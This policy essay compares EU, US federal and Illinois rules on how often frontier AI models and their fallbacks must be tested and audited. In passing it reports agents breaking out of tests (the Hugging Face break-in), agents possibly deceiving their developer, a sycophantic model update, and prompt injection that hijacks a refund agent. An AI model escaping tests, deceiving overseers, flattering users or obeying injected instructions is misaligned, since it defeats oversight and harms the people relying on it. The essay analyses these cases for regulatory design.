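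One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that harmonised standards were late. These are detailed technical specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act they cover. They matter here because Article 15 doesn't specify how resilient a system must be. The new dates are fixed, so the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. A company that sells a mammography model to private clinics before August 2028 could therefore stay exempt from Article 15 by not making major design changes, even ones that would give the model a better fallback.

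### The most capable general models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the article doesn't specify how often to repeat the tests.

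It also applies to models, but a fallback is often part of the software around them, so a developer could red-team Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 separately and never attack the handover between them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, specifies some of the timing for testing. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to show that they comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

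Signatories assess a model's risks before release and run lighter evaluations at set points afterwards. They must update the report they submit to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think their original case for the model's safety no longer holds. For the most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

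Both the developer's own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model. The Code waives the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exemption could cover many monthly updates. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, gives a simpler description of the duty in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), saying that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them.

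### Voluntary testing in the United States

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that they decide who is responsible for doing so. It also recommends that they demonstrate that the system can fail safely. This comes closer to a test of the fallback than Article 15 of the EU AI Act does, but the framework is voluntary.

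Government testing before release is voluntary too. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already had agreements with major developers to check models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second route. The head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

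The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, so the government's power to stop a model did not depend on the scheme. Officials finalised the scheme's details in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an updated model needs a new test. If every monthly update needed one, a full 30-day review would end just as the next update was ready.

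On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which include the most specific advice on fallbacks. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (the US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI) describes several that would test fallbacks. Under these practices, operators should attack their own controls before relying on them, and their monitors too. After an incident, they should check that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before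 restarting any agents.

These practices respond to incidents like OpenAI's and are less useful for a shop under daily attack. They define a control incident as an agent doing something significant that nobody instructed it to do. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. If an attacker tricked an agent into emptying the refund account, the main definition would therefore not cover it, although the same shutdown checks would help.

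### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the federal government. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York also regulate these developers but don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, applies its audit requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model.

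The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties and whether its internal controls work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit in the signed law in similar terms. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or test its fallback. The framework must describe how the developer responds to serious incidents, but the engrossed text doesn't require a drill.

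Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of such a catastrophe. An ordinary jailbreak or a hijacked refund agent would not qualify.

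### How often is often enough?

These rules use four kinds of trigger for testing or review. The table applies each to a model that its developer updates every month and strangers attack every day:

| Trigger | Examples | With monthly updates | With daily attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Illinois audit (yearly); Code of Practice report (at least every six months) | Most versions come and go between reviews | A new weakness can stay open for months |
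| Significant change | Illinois model report; new EU conformity assessment | Works only if each update counts as significant | Misses new attacks on an unchanged model |
| Incident | Illinois 72-hour report; federal checks before restarting agents | Applies to any version | Starts only after harm has occurred and somebody has noticed |
| Continuous | EU duty to monitor models after release | Covers every version | Can catch attacks in progress, if the monitor recognises them |

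A yearly test by itself is far too slow. If an update introduces a weakness at a random point in the year, attackers can exploit it for an average of about six months before the next test. Testing every six months cuts this to about three months. Both figures assume that the test finds the weakness and that no later update removes it first.

Testing after each significant change is better, but someone has to decide which changes are significant. The Illinois bill leaves this mostly to the developer, whose framework must explain when a modified model needs a new report. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic to be minor. A developer could also make 12 small changes in a year, none of them significant alone, and end up with a very different model. Running a short set of regression tests on every update, and saving expensive human red-teaming for larger changes,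 would be safer.

A requirement triggered by an incident takes effect only once someone detects the incident. Anthropic didn't discover its model's January 2026 break-in until August, so a 72-hour deadline would have started about seven months late. Incident reviews are still essential, because attackers are likely to reuse an attack that has worked.

Of the four, only continuous monitoring can keep up with daily attacks, but it can't show whether the fallback would work after an alarm. A company could monitor a refund agent perfectly for a year and then discover that the fallback web form had stopped working months earlier.

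A developer whose model changes monthly needs automated tests of each release, automated monitoring afterwards, deeper reviews when incidents call for them, and a yearly audit to check that the company did these things. The audit's slowness matters much less if it examines the testing process, which changes more slowly than the model.

### Who must test the fallback?

No rule described here explicitly requires a company to trigger its fallback on a regular schedule and measure the result. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest among the binding rules, because its tests should cover the stop procedure and any backup needed for Article 15. However, it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The October practices are much clearer but voluntary. ASTM's aviation standard counts a backup only in conditions where its designers have shown that it works, and AI law could adopt the same principle.

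Regulators have only just begun to enforce the duties to test general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most capable models got extra questions about Article 55.

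On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Punto Informatico calls the requests an investigation, but Virkkunen told ECO that requests for information always come first and an investigation may follow. As of early December, the only known enforcement of Article 55 was sending questions. The audits in Illinois have not begun.

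It is also unclear how far the AI Act covers the incidents that prompted those questions, because many of the agents were still being tested. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the rules take effect if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If courts accept this reading, the Commission could act after a breakout but would have little power to require safer tests beforehand.

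### Paperwork or evidence?

Critics argue that testing duties reward companies for producing documents. The *Checklist* from PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, shows how this can happen. It is based on the 2019 Guidelines and has boxes to tick for assessing possible attacks and for having a fallback plan. A company could tick both without ever switching off its main model to see whether the fallback works.

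Three civil-society groups make a similar complaint about the AI Act in an open letter to EU leaders. They argue that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

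The Illinois audit has a related weakness because developers write the frameworks that auditors check them against. A developer that promises little may find it easier to comply than one that promises a lot. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The engrossed bill bars financial ties between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage of the White House accord because it avoids government licensing. That is a fair point about flexibility, but letting developers choose their auditors still creates a conflict of interest.

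The reply to the critics is that records make later checks possible. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching transcripts it had kept. Cato says audits can help courts tell a reckless developer from a careful one that had an accident. Virkkunen's account also supports keeping records. She told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

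The Illinois bill's guarantee of access is an even greater benefit. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's agents, OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The bill entitles auditors to everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes, but it can't exclude dates that might reflect badly on it. Few people may be qualified to use this access at first. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

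The critics are right about duties that end once a company produces a document, as most current ones do. These duties would be much more useful if auditors also had to rerun a few of the developer's past tests, chosen at random, and trigger the fallback without warning. Both checks would take days rather than months, and a company would find it hard to pass the fallback check with paperwork alone.
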